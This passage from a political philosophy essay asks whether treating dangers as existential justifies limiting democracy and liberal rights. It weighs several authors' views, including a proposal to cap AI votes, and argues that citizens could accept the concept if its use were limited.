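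Goldstein and Salib also argue that elections, separated powers and individual rights prevent any one institution from becoming dominant enough to impose its values permanently. This should matter most to people who accept the shared list. Porter and Gibbons define existential catastrophe to include permanent oppression, so they would have to count any increase in that danger against an experiment without democracy. Goldstein and Salib would, however, consider departing from equal voting by capping the share of votes that AIs could cast if anyone could cheaply produce millions of AI voters who shared their opinions.

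Barrett and Schmidt think concern for the long term is more likely to strengthen the practical case for democracy than to weaken it. They cite evidence that democracies have better human rights records and fight fewer wars, especially with one another. Even defenders of authoritarian climate policy often admit that existing authoritarian governments have poor environmental records. The only systematic attempt Barrett and Schmidt know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found a strong positive correlation with democracy. That correlation could partly reflect wealth. All this evidence also has little bearing on the liberal non-democracies that Porter and Gibbons have in mind, because hardly any have existed.

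### What liberal citizens could accept

Much of this dispute is about whether democracy produces good results. But many citizens value their vote because it shows that they are nobody's inferior. Such a citizen will not be reassured to hear that the current evidence favours letting her keep it. If calling a danger existential gives people a reason to reconsider whether she should have a vote, she has a reason to resist the label even when the danger is real.

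She may also worry about her other rights. Porter and Gibbons say that the parties may also have reason to reject any of Rawls's other requirements that hinder efforts to prevent existential catastrophes. Freedom of speech, for example, may not always minimise the risk from engineered viruses, since it may protect people who publish instructions for making them. Although Porter and Gibbons keep freedom of speech in their present proposal, their reasoning does not guarantee it.

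She could more easily support a concept with a limited use. Governments would use the shared list to decide which dangers to study, and would justify their spending by its benefits to people alive today. A law that restricted basic liberties would need the same justification and the same votes as any other, and would lapse unless legislators renewed it. Advocates would have to commit to these limits in advance, much as Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to commit to cost-benefit analysis. Clara and David would still disagree about the treaty. But if David lost the vote, he could still accept the concept, because he could campaign against the treaty when it came up for renewal.

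Under these limits, a democracy might reject a precaution that would have saved everyone. A total utilitarian who believes that humanity's whole future depends on one vote will find this very hard to accept, and David may too if he later changes his mind about the danger. But if the winners could also use the concept to take away David's vote, he would have no reason to keep sharing it with them.
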